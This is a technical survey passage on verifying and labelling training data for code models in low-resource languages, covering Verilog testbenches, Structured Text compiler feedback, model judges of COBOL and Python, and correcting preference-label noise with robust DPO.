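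Even human-written benchmarks contain such mismatches. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes an RTLLM problem whose specification names the module `freq_diveven` while the testbench uses `freq_divbyeven`. In another problem, the specification allows an output signal to arrive with the eighth input bit or one cycle later, but the testbench accepts only the later timing.

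If one model writes the specification, design and testbench, wrong designs can pass, as wrong programs did when the Q team's model wrote its own tests. Correct designs can also fail. *VHDLSuite* (2026), which covers another hardware language, VHDL, reports that a model wrote a correct design but miscalculated a 64-bit constant in its testbench. The testbench rejected the design until the third round of repairs, so with fewer rounds the pipeline would have discarded a correct example.

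*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2025) checks each module's description by translating it back into code. DeepSeek-V3 describes a GitHub module in English, DeepSeek-R1 writes a new module from that description, and a simulation compares the two circuits. If they behave differently, either the description or the new module must have lost something, so the pair is unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

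Zhu, Huang and colleagues also prove that if the round trip always preserves the circuit, both translations are correct. The proof assumes that any translation a model produces with certainty is correct, so it does not rule out mistakes that models make consistently. The check also favours tasks that DeepSeek-R1 can already solve, much as MultiPL-T favoured functions its translator could translate.

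The comparison needs no model. The program Yosys finds the module's inputs, outputs, clocks and resets. The checker feeds the same random inputs to both circuits and compares their outputs each time the clock changes. For a typical clocked circuit, it runs 100 sequences of 500 cycles with the expected resets and another 100 with random resets. A design earns a reward of 1 only if its outputs match the reference's in every test and the model's answer has the required format.

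The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on DeepSeek-R1's answers to 87,000 problems that the original model could not solve. They then ran reinforcement learning on 3,100 problems that had passed the round trip and that the fine-tuned model did not always solve. Fine-tuning raised pass@1 on VerilogEval from 31.3% to 65.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 68.8%. On RTLLM, the corresponding scores were 36.1%, 57.2% and 68.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the final model on VerilogEval (77.5%) but lower on RTLLM (64.7%).

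Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained with DeepSeek-R1's unchecked designs as references, to test whether the original references mattered. The model received noticeably lower rewards throughout training, which is consistent with faulty references. However, lower rewards do not necessarily mean a worse model, and the team does not report benchmark scores for this version.

### Measured error rates

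The same team measured how much their checker improved on testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3. They first ran each reference module against its own testbench, which it should always pass. They then had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle bugs into clocked circuits and counted how many each method caught.

| | Model-written testbench | Automatic comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reference rejected | 7.6% | 0.3% |
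| Inserted bugs caught | 40% | 65% |

The first row probably understates how often the test rejects correct designs (false negatives), because a correct design written differently from the reference can fail in more ways than the reference itself. The second row may overstate false positives in ordinary use, since many of a weak model's mistakes are easier to catch than subtle bugs. Even so, the automatic method missed about a third of the inserted bugs.

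Huang and colleagues ran a larger comparison of two testbench methods on 3,046 variants of VerilogEval designs, about half of them faulty. In one method, a model wrote a testbench and revised it up to five times. The other, STG, generated a testbench from fixed templates and compared each design with a trusted reference. The model-written testbenches gave the wrong verdict on 285 designs (9.4%), compared with 76 (2.5%) for STG.

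The model-written testbenches mostly erred by accepting bad designs. They passed roughly 240 of about 1,500 faulty designs, or 16%, and rejected about 3% of the correct ones. The effect of these errors depends on how often the model being trained writes correct designs. If only one in five of its designs is correct, about 40% of those that pass would be faulty.

These testbenches had also been revised several times. When Huang and colleagues generated testbenches for 115,000 problems in a single attempt, only 71.3% compiled. STG's testbenches always compile because the program fills in a working template.

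Random inputs can leave parts of a circuit untested, even with a perfect reference. In one test, a circuit with 15 states had to recognise a specific 15-bit sequence, and random inputs never reached its last four states. STG can instead work out how the states connect and choose inputs that lead through all of them. Formal equivalence checking proves that two circuits behave identically for every input, but *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that it takes more computing and still needs a trusted reference.

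### Testing without a reference

A new specification often has no reference design, so CorrectBench, a method for generating testbenches, has a model write many imperfect designs from the specification and runs the testbench on all of them. If most designs fail in the same situation, the testbench is probably at fault, and the model revises that part. According to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), 70.13% of CorrectBench's testbenches pass evaluation, compared with 72.22% for ConfiBench, which combines several testbenches and leaves out risky situations. Judging a testbench by the majority of designs fails when most of them contain the same misreading of the specification, because a correct test then appears to be wrong.

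*ChipMATE* (2026) uses one model to write Verilog and another to write a Python program that should behave the same way. Neither model sees the other's work. A tool compares the outputs of the Verilog and Python code cycle by cycle, and both models revise their code until the outputs match or they run out of turns. *ChipMATE* first trains each model separately, then trains both together with reinforcement learning. Models usually write better Python than Verilog, which should make the Python version a useful check. But both models can still misinterpret an ambiguous specification in the same way.

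### Comparing the results

Four of the teams trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model and tested it on version 2 of RTLLM. The table shows the pass@1 scores they report.

| Method | Before training | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPrefer | 40.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| *QiMeng-SALV* | 33.2% | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| VERIRL | 40.5% | – | 63.3% |
| CodeV-R1 | 36.1% | 57.2% | 68.0% |

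The starting scores should be the same, but they differ by up to 7 points, and Huang and colleagues measured only 29.3%. Prompts and sampling settings evidently affect the results a great deal, so small differences between methods mean little.

RTLLM's own testbenches may also be unreliable. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) inserted small faults into RTLLM's reference designs, such as a reversed comparison, and counted how many the testbenches caught. Of the testbenches for the 46 designs he could audit, 72% caught fewer than 95% of the faults. Three caught none, so they would pass almost any design with the right connections. The 95% threshold is strict, and 14 of the 60 testbenches Bhadra wrote for his own benchmark also miss it.

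When Huang and colleagues tested the released VERIRL model, it scored 71.8% on RTLLM, higher than its developers had reported, but only 60.8% on VerilogEval, below the reported 67.2%. On CVDP, a newer and harder benchmark, it scored 18.1%, not far above the original model's 13.6% and well below CodeV-R1's 34.5%. This suggests that VERIRL's training improved its performance on RTLLM more than its general ability to write Verilog.

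Huang and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model using only SFT on 43,000 examples that STG had verified. It scored 63.1% on RTLLM, 70.5% on VerilogEval and 32.4% on CVDP. They conclude that the value of complex reinforcement learning for Verilog remains questionable. Their model did slightly better than CodeV-R1 on VerilogEval and CVDP when each had ten attempts per problem, but CodeV-R1 led by 2 to 5 points on all three benchmarks with a single attempt. The two models also learnt from different teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It does show that SFT on reliably checked examples can achieve most of the improvement without reinforcement learning.

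## Compilers and model judges in place of expert raters

Preference training needs a label for every pair of programs, and in a low-resource language few people can supply one. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, mainly because it takes time, specialised knowledge and money. The Verilog teams avoided human raters by simulating circuits. Other developers label pairs by running tests, compiling the code or asking another model.

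### Pairs from running the code

For Python, developers usually judge programs by running them. In PLUM (2024), GPT-4 writes tests for each problem, and PLUM ranks the candidate solutions by their test results. According to *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), PLUM used few tests and ended up with an uneven mix of good and bad programs, so it had to train with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

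*CodeDPO* doesn't assume that the tests are right. For each problem, a model writes 15 solutions and a set of tests, and every solution runs against every test. All programs and tests start with a score of 1, and the scores then change in rounds:

new program score = (1 − d) · old score + d · (sum of the scores of the tests it passes).

Tests likewise gain score from the programs that pass them. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 1, and program C passes only test 3. With d = 0.5, the programs score 2.0, 1.25 and 1.0 after two rounds. B and C each pass one test, but B ranks higher because A also passes test 1. Zhang and colleagues used d = 0.85 and ten rounds. They built 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed, all in Python, at a cost of about $80.

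Like CorrectBench's majority vote for Verilog, this scoring can fail when most of a model's programs share a misunderstanding.

A more recent method, from *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026), labels individual functions. A model splits Python reference solutions into functions and writes tests for each one. The researchers check a function from a new program by swapping it for the original in the reference solution and running that function's tests. They train with KTO, using one label for the whole program and one for each function that has tests. A program that fails because of one bad function can still provide good examples.

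The function labels usually identify the fault. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions marked faulty with reference versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of random functions. The gains from training were small but consistent. Over three runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, function labels raised the average score on a hard benchmark to 12.8%, from 11.3% with whole-program labels alone. The method would suit a language in which models rarely get a whole program right, but it needs reference solutions and a model that can write tests.

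### The Siemens experiment

Siemens researchers had no tests for Structured Text, a language for programming the computers that run industrial machinery, called programmable logic controllers (PLCs). In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (Haag, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024), they used a compiler and GPT-3.5 as raters.

They started with Phi-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 1,300 examples. About 300 came from OSCAT, a public library of PLC code. The rest were Python solutions that GPT-4 had converted. They then ran nine rounds of this loop:

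1. Draw prompts at random from a pool of 1,000, and have the current model write 15 programs for each.
2. Compile all the programs.
3. Ask GPT-3.5 to mark each program that compiles as good or bad. If none compiles, ask it to mark all 15.
4. Pair every program marked good with every program that was marked bad or did not compile.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The model writes new programs in each round, so the preference pairs reflect its current mistakes. No one has to write more Structured Text, since the loop needs only prompts.

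Suppose that 6 of the 15 programs compile and GPT-3.5 marks 2 of those as good:

| Result | Programs | Role in the pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, marked good | 2 | Chosen | – |
| Compiles, marked bad | 4 | Rejected | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Does not compile | 9 | Rejected | 2 × 9 = 18 |

Of the 26 pairs, 18 (69%) contrast a program that compiles with one that doesn't. Most of the signal therefore concerns syntax and types, and only 8 pairs depend entirely on GPT-3.5's rating of what the code does. This limits the damage from poor ratings, because even if one of the two chosen programs is wrong, its nine pairs with programs that don't compile still teach the model to write code that compiles.

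The judge's mistakes matter more as the model improves, because more of the pairs contrast two programs that compile. At the compile and correctness rates that Haag and colleagues report after training, about half of the pairs would be of this kind.

Pairing every good program with every bad one also gives some prompts far more influence than others. A prompt with one good program out of 15 produces 14 pairs, while one with seven produces 56. The prompts the model fails most often therefore contribute least, unless the developer caps the number of pairs per prompt.

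Haag and colleagues tested the model on 200 other prompts, using GPT-4 to judge correctness. The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% for the original Phi-3 to about 70%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. The share that GPT-4 judged correct peaked at around 45%, and about 39% both compiled and were judged correct. Most of the improvement came early, and then the scores levelled off.

The compile rate is the most reliable of these results because a compiler measured it. However, some of the gain must come from the initial fine-tuning, and Haag and colleagues do not report results for a version trained on compiler feedback alone, so it is unclear how much GPT-3.5's judgements added.

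The correctness figures come from GPT-4's ratings. Haag and colleagues chose GPT-4 so that GPT-3.5, the training judge, would not grade programs its own feedback had shaped. But both models came from OpenAI and received the same prompt, which included "You can tolerate minor mistakes or errors." No one ran the programs against tests, though Haag and colleagues recommend adding unit and functional tests. If the 45% and 39% come from the same round, GPT-4 rated as correct about a fifth of the programs that did not compile.

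### Judging a language the model cannot write

The Siemens method assumes that a model can judge code in a language it writes poorly. Haag and colleagues argue that Structured Text resembles Pascal, which was common in the GPT models' training data. They did not compare the model's judgments with those of PLC engineers.

A language's resemblance to a common one helps models write code in it, at least on easy tasks. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares four models on common languages, on low-resource ones such as Racket and Julia, and on Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no public code. The models did far worse on Gleam and MoonBit, but could still complete trivial tasks whose answers look the same in Java. Judging code might be easier than writing it because it doesn't require recalling the exact syntax, but it still requires understanding what the code does.

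Unlike an ordinary Pascal program, a Structured Text program runs on a PLC in repeated cycles called scans. In each scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs the code and updates its outputs, and some values carry over to the next scan. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 301 Structured Text tasks that compares a program's outputs with those of a reference after every scan.

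One task is a shift register, which should move each stored bit one place along. GPT-4o wrote the assignments in this order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The first line overwrites `Q0` before the second line copies it, so the new bit ends up in all four places. The correct program assigns `Q3` first. A judge that is good at Pascal could catch this, because assignments work the same way there. But five models produced 157 programs that ran and gave wrong outputs, and a third of these had faults for which skill in Pascal is less useful: faults in timing, in values kept between scans or in detecting when a signal changes.

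Models can now write Structured Text. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.5 wrote programs that compiled on 96.7% of the tasks and matched the reference on 84.4%. Qwen3.6-27B, which a company can run on its own computers, reached 80.1% and 69.8%. The Siemens approach is therefore now more relevant to rarer languages.

The benchmark also shows that programs can compile and still be wrong. Across eight models, 84.9% of programs compiled but only 74.6% were correct. The gap was 4 points for tasks with references of up to 20 lines and 24 points for those over 80 lines. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that plans the program first and then repairs it using compiler errors. It raised the compile rate to 90.5%, but the share of correct programs stayed about the same, at 74.4%. A model trained only to satisfy the compiler could likewise produce more programs that compile without producing more correct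 ones.

For a PLC, the obvious alternative to a judge is to run the code. Tests need to check every scan, because checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs. Chen and colleagues also had each model write tests from the specification before it wrote any code. They sampled five programs, repaired those that did not compile and used the tests to choose one, which raised the share of correct programs to 83.3%. The gain comes partly from the repairs and extra attempts. Still, the same tests could label preference pairs, and they would at least check the code's behaviour.

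### How accurate model judges are

Most evaluations of model judges on code use common languages, where the judges should perform best. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on Java and Python functions and compared their judgments with test results. The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, from the same family as the model that graded the Siemens results. Nechnech and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on Python functions. Its task was easier because it could read the tests and only had to predict whether the function would pass.

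The last column of the table shows how often the judge's approval would be right if only one program in five were correct, as might happen in a low-resource language.

| Judge and language | Correct code approved | Faulty code approved | Approved code that is correct, if 1 in 5 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 72% | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 46% | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Python | 52% | 6% | 69% |

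Under these conditions, GPT-4-turbo's approval is weak evidence that a program is correct, since 20% of programs picked at random would be correct. GPT-5.4 mini's approval is much stronger evidence, but the model rejects nearly half of the correct functions.

Those rejections harm training. Nechnech and colleagues replaced the function labels from tests with labels from GPT-5.4 mini and trained the same 3-billion-parameter model again. Its score on the hard benchmark fell from 12.8% to 9.5%, below the 11.5% it reached without any function labels. Although the judge agreed with the tests 73% of the time, most of its errors were rejections of correct code, so training pushed the model away from functions that worked.

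GPT-3.5, the judge in the Siemens loop, did worse than GPT-4-turbo. Crupi and colleagues had both models judge human-written functions that all passed their tests. In Java, GPT-3.5 approved about 28% of them and GPT-4-turbo about 53%. Relative to how much of the code worked, both approved more of the code from other models. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. If so, a judge could penalise the idiomatic code that experts in a low-resource language write.

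The judges also changed their verdicts when code was rewritten without changing its behavior. Crupi and colleagues rewrote correct functions that both GPT models had approved, for example by turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5 rejected about half. Both models caught at least 88% of bugs inserted into the same functions, so their verdicts did partly reflect what the code does, but some of GPT-3.5's success may come from rejecting anything that looks unusual.

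Fewer measurements exist for low-resource languages. Some of the models that reviewed Verilog modules were also too strict and rejected many correct designs. IBM researchers found judges that were too lenient on COBOL, an old business language that is scarce in training data. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) gave 100 COBOL programs with deliberate errors to four judges that IBM used in production. The judges found between 45% and 63% of the known problems.

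Even these figures are probably too high, because Fandina and colleagues counted only problems that either the judge or a rule-based checker had found and left out any that both missed. Every program contained errors, so the test could not measure how often the judges would reject good COBOL.

### Notes and ordering that sway a judge

A judge's choice can also depend on how the prompt presents the two programs. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), three models chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same programming task. The researchers added a short note about the first answer without changing the code. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the correct program.

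| Note about the first program | First program is correct | Second program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| It follows a standard expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| It is a refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| It has rich formatting and engaging trivia | 64.0% | 79.8% |

Without a note, the judge slightly favoured the second program, but a note calling the first one a refined revision reversed this preference. The GPT model that Zhao and colleagues tested was also vulnerable to such notes. When it had to pick the correct one of two unit tests, the note about formatting and trivia lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

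A developer can remove some of this bias by asking the judge about each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and keeping only the pairs where it picks the same program both times. Removing comments from the code also helps prevent bias toward programs whose comments call them refined or expert. The Siemens prompt put all the programs for a problem in one list, so their order may have influenced its verdicts too.

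### What a judge can add

Despite these errors, a judge can look for qualities that a compiler ignores. The most basic is doing what the prompt asked, although tests check this better when they exist. He and colleagues also list readability, usefulness and good practice, which are hard to test. IBM's COBOL experts looked for more specific faults, such as failing to check whether a call succeeded or opening a resource that the system manages itself. Code with these faults can compile and run correctly until something goes wrong.

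Judges may be more reliable on some of these qualities than on correctness. In a second experiment, Crupi and colleagues asked nine people and five models to rate summaries of Java and Python functions. GPT-4-turbo's ratings of how well a summary covered the code agreed with the human ratings at 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its verdicts on whether code was correct agreed with the tests at only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two scales differ slightly and rating a summary is not the same as rating code style.

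Putting documentation in the prompt may not be enough to prepare a judge for an unfamiliar language, because general guidance doesn't reliably help. When Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the same guidelines as the human raters, its agreement with them fell on all three qualities in both languages, including a drop from 0.36 to 0.03 for conciseness in Python. When the prompt also asked the model to reason step by step, the guidelines improved agreement on some qualities and reduced it on others.

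Guidance about the specific program works better. Fandina and colleagues wrote a rule-based checker that scans each COBOL program for more than 30 common faults and adds what it finds to the judge's prompt. With these hints, the best judge covered 74% of the known problems, though much of the gain came from confirming faults the checker had already found. The hints also caused the judges to miss other problems, so they found only 45% to 70% of those they had reported without hints. A developer could avoid this by running the judge once without hints and combining its findings with the checker's.

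A style guide for a low-resource language could be used the same way, with a checker applying the rules that can be automated and the judge evaluating the rest.

Developers can test a model judge before training with it, whatever its prompt contains. *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) describes a way to do this without expert labels, which COBOL projects like IBM's can use.

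One way to test a judge is to have a model insert errors into working COBOL programs, then add more errors to the damaged versions. This gives three versions of each program in a known order of quality, and a good judge should score each version lower than the one before. The test covers faults better than style, and errors that a model inserts on purpose may be easier to spot than those it makes by accident.

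## How label noise grows when expert raters are few

Inserted errors can show whether a model judge notices faults, but only experienced programmers can say whether it picks the code they would rather maintain. When few of them are available, preference labels get worse for four reasons:

- Less skilled raters replace the experts and make more mistakes.
- Each pair gets one label instead of several, so nobody outvotes a mistake.
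- No two raters label the same pair, so nobody knows how often they would disagree.
- One expert's taste becomes the standard for the whole language.

Rater skill matters most when running the code doesn't show which program is better. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 software developers chose the better of two programs. They scored 84.9% on pairs that differed in correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The security score is low mainly because the developers called 73.9% of those pairs a tie, and each tie counted as half right. This implies that they were right about 87% of the time when they did choose. Letting raters answer "can't tell" therefore produces fewer but fairly accurate labels, whereas forcing them to choose would have made them guess on most of the security pairs. A Python programmer judging idiomatic OCaml would face much the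 same difficulty.

Experts also disagree when nobody has made a mistake, because their tastes differ. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts rate 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with three experts per pair. Both programs in a pair did the same job but differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. On a six-point scale, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.74 points, compared with 1.94 for random ratings. For commenting, the average difference was 1.93, so the experts had essentially no shared standard. If a single expert had labelled these pairs, the data would have shown no disagreement, and a model trained on it would have learnt one person's views on comments.

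### What a wrong label costs

The flip rate, e, is the share of labels that point the wrong way. Suppose experts would prefer program A to program B with probability P, and a less reliable rater reverses their verdict at random with probability e. The rater then reports A with probability

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = P + (1 − 2P)e.

With P = 90% and e = 35%, the result is 62%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 12, a factor of 1 − 2e, or 0.3. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead in score falls from 2.2 to 0.5.

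*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO learns the 62% even from unlimited data. More labels from the same rater don't remove the bias, but they do help establish which program is better, since A is still expected to get most of the labels as long as e is below one half. Label noise multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e, and the random error in an average of n labels shrinks with the square root of n, so compensating for the weaker signal takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

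| Rater's accuracy | Signal left, 1 − 2e | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 11 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 |

One label from a 90% expert is thus worth about seven from a 65% rater on close calls. The ratio rises to about 18 for pairs on which all experts would agree, because the expert's labels then hardly vary. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found flip rates of 20% to 40% in preference data from both people and models, so raters at the lower end of the table are common even outside low-resource languages.

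### Majority votes and shared mistakes

If three raters are each right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 72%.

Five such raters reach 76%, and it takes 17 to match one 90% expert.

Since a model can easily generate new pairs, a team short of raters usually learns more by labelling more pairs once than by voting on fewer. By the formula above, a team whose raters are right 65% of the time needs about 11 singly labelled pairs to match one perfectly labelled pair. With three votes on each pair, it needs only about 5 pairs but 16 labels. However, a team that labels each pair only once can no longer measure e.

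Voting also helps less when raters make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had already labelled. If k raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

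The result was similar for choosing the better of two answers, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from two companies. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, so people also share mistakes, but less than the models do. None of the main tests involved code, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ for code review.

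Such a correlation makes a small panel less accurate. Suppose that all raters make the same choice for the same reason on 39% of pairs and choose independently on the rest. If each rater is right 65% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 69% of the time instead of 72%, and a majority vote of five is right 72% of the time instead of 76%.

Shared habits can do more damage than that. If Python programmers choose the idiomatic Racket program over a Python-like one only 40% of the time, a majority of five will choose it only 32% of the time, so adding raters with the same background makes the label worse. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

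### How often experts agree about code

The assumption that an expert is right 90% of the time is reasonable for some tasks. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), a collection of votes on pairs of model-written programs, two experts relabelled 470 comparisons after running the code. Both had more than five years of experience with the languages involved. They agreed on 83.2% of the comparisons, which is the rate we would expect if each were right 91% of the time and their mistakes were independent. The 91% estimate is too high if the experts tended to make the same mistakes, and too low if some of their disagreements were about taste.

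Other tasks produce much less agreement. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), expert annotators sorted 60 code review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation in SE Tasks* (2025) reports average agreement of only about 0.31 among human raters of generated code in one dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the two experts in *BigCodeArena* was 0.67 on the same scale.

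Giving raters test programs to run probably helps them agree. For *CoSQA+* (2024), a benchmark for finding code that answers a question, experts with test programs reached an agreement of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for annotators without them. The two groups may have differed in skill, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

None of these studies varies the number of raters for a low-resource language. For OCaml or Racket, the increase in label noise from having one expert instead of five is therefore an estimate from the formulas above, which assume random mistakes.

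### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it during training. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary DPO loss with

robust loss = [ (1 − e) · L(A over B) − e · L(B over A) ] / (1 − 2e),

where A is the program labelled better and L is the DPO loss for the order in brackets. The second term subtracts the loss that the opposite label would have produced. Averaged over random flips, the result is exactly the loss that clean labels would have given.

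In the earlier example of two OCaml functions that sum a list, the DPO loss was 0.63 with the right label, and it would have been 0.76 with the wrong one. At a flip rate of 35%, the two losses compare as follows:

| | Right label (65%) | Wrong label (35%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Robust loss | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The robust loss has the correct average, but the gap between its two values is more than three times as wide. In general the gap grows by 1/(1 − 2e), and the variance that flips add to the loss is

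e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)² × (gap between the two DPO losses)².

The first factor is 0.14 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 35% and 25 at 45%. When the flip rate is near 50%, the labels are almost pure noise, and the correction amplifies that noise.

The gradient shows the same trade-off. DPO gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, and robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to it. At a 35% error rate, the addition is about 1.2, larger than any weight DPO would give. Every pair, including the mislabelled ones, therefore strongly affects the update, and the correct majority must cancel the mistakes. With a few hundred labels, much of that cancelling may not happen. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples as DPO needs with clean labels, so the correction removes the bias but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

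Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training a small model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, after randomly flipping the labels on 40% of them. On a positivity scale from 0 to 1, the reviews averaged 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. They gave robust DPO the flip rate. In practice, they suggest trying several values for the rate and keeping the one that works best on held-out data, but comparing them fairly takes some reliable labels.

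Robust DPO's advantage over DPO can be small when nobody has added label flips. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on chat data in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. Averaged over their benchmarks, robust DPO beat DPO by 1.3 points with a Llama 3 model and by 0.4 points with a Mistral model. A reward model had labelled the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, so there may have been few flips.

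### When hard pairs get the worst labels

Robust DPO uses one flip rate for the whole dataset, but raters make more mistakes on hard or unfamiliar code. Suppose that 70% of pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 10%, and 30% are hard, with a flip rate of 45%. The average flip rate is 20.5%, so a single correction divides every signal by 0.59. The easy pairs then have 136% of their proper influence and the hard ones 17%. For a low-resource language, the model would learn mainly from differences a generalist can see, such as an obvious syntax error, and very little from those that require an expert to judge.

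Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair while the model trains. They use three kinds of clues: the length of the answers, how improbable the model finds them, and how far apart the model scores them. If p is the model's probability that the label is right and eᵢ is the pair's estimated flip rate, the loss is

−log[ (1 − eᵢ)p + eᵢ(1 − p) ].

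A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training. Above 50%, the model learns the opposite of the label.

Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a chat dataset and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. With their method, the model ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% with DPO and 64.0% with robust DPO. The test suited their method, because they chose which labels to flip using a formula based on the same kinds of clues the method uses. On the original labels, a smaller model trained with their method ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for one trained with DPO, but its answers won no more comparisons than the DPO model's.

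These clues may work less well for a language that was rare in the model's training data. The model will assign low probability to most OCaml, including good OCaml, so low probability is weak evidence that the rater made a mistake. Methods that discount labels that conflict with the model's preferences carry a similar risk. Liang and colleagues, for example, reduce the influence of pairs with such labels and filter out those with the highest loss. If the model prefers loops and an expert marks the recursive Racket program as better, these methods may treat the expert's label as noise, even though it is the most useful kind for training the model.

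### A small expert dataset at NVIDIA

Experts can also write examples instead of labelling pairs. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how NVIDIA did this for its own engineers. Its specialists prepared 1,430 questions with answers: 302 on chip design, 480 on scripts for design tools and 648 on summarising and assigning bugs. The team mixed these with a far larger set of general chat examples and used them to fine-tune Llama 2 models already trained on the company's internal code and documents.

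The team saved expert time by starting from scripts already in use. A model added comments explaining the code, and experts corrected the comments and wrote a matching request for each script.

The table compares two 70-billion-parameter models, one trained with the expert examples and one without. For scripts, it shows the share of tasks solved within five attempts. For the other tasks, people rated the answers from 1 to 7.

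| Task | General examples only | With expert examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts for an in-house Python tool, easy | 19% | 49% |
| Scripts for an in-house Python tool, medium | 11% | 32% |
| Scripts for a commercial tool, easy | 29% | 45% |
| Scripts for a commercial tool, medium | 52% | 56% |
| Answering engineers' questions | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Suggesting who should handle a bug | 5.5 | 4.3 |

A few hundred expert scripts helped most with the in-house tool, which no public model could have been trained on. The medium sets had fewer than 30 tasks each, so results on the easy sets are better evidence.

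The lower question-answering scores may come from labels that no expert made. The training method needed a quality score for every example, and Liu and colleagues used a scoring model trained only on general chat. It gave the specialists' answers slightly lower marks for correctness and helpfulness than general answers, and they used those marks unchanged. They blame a poor fit between their data and the scoring system. With ordinary SFT, which needs no scores, the expert examples raised the rating for engineers' questions from 4.7 to 4.9.

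Training repeatedly on the small set of expert examples did not make up for its size. When the team ran SFT on the set more than once, the model began answering questions with irrelevant passages from those examples.

### Spending a week of expert time

The developers in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* took an average of 7.8 minutes per pair. At that rate, a 40-hour week produces about 300 labels. A model judge that is right 65% of the time would need about 2,100 labels to provide as much information, but it can produce them quickly. Experts are therefore more useful for finding where the judge goes wrong than for producing labels in bulk, and they shouldn't spend time on pairs that a compiler or test can settle.

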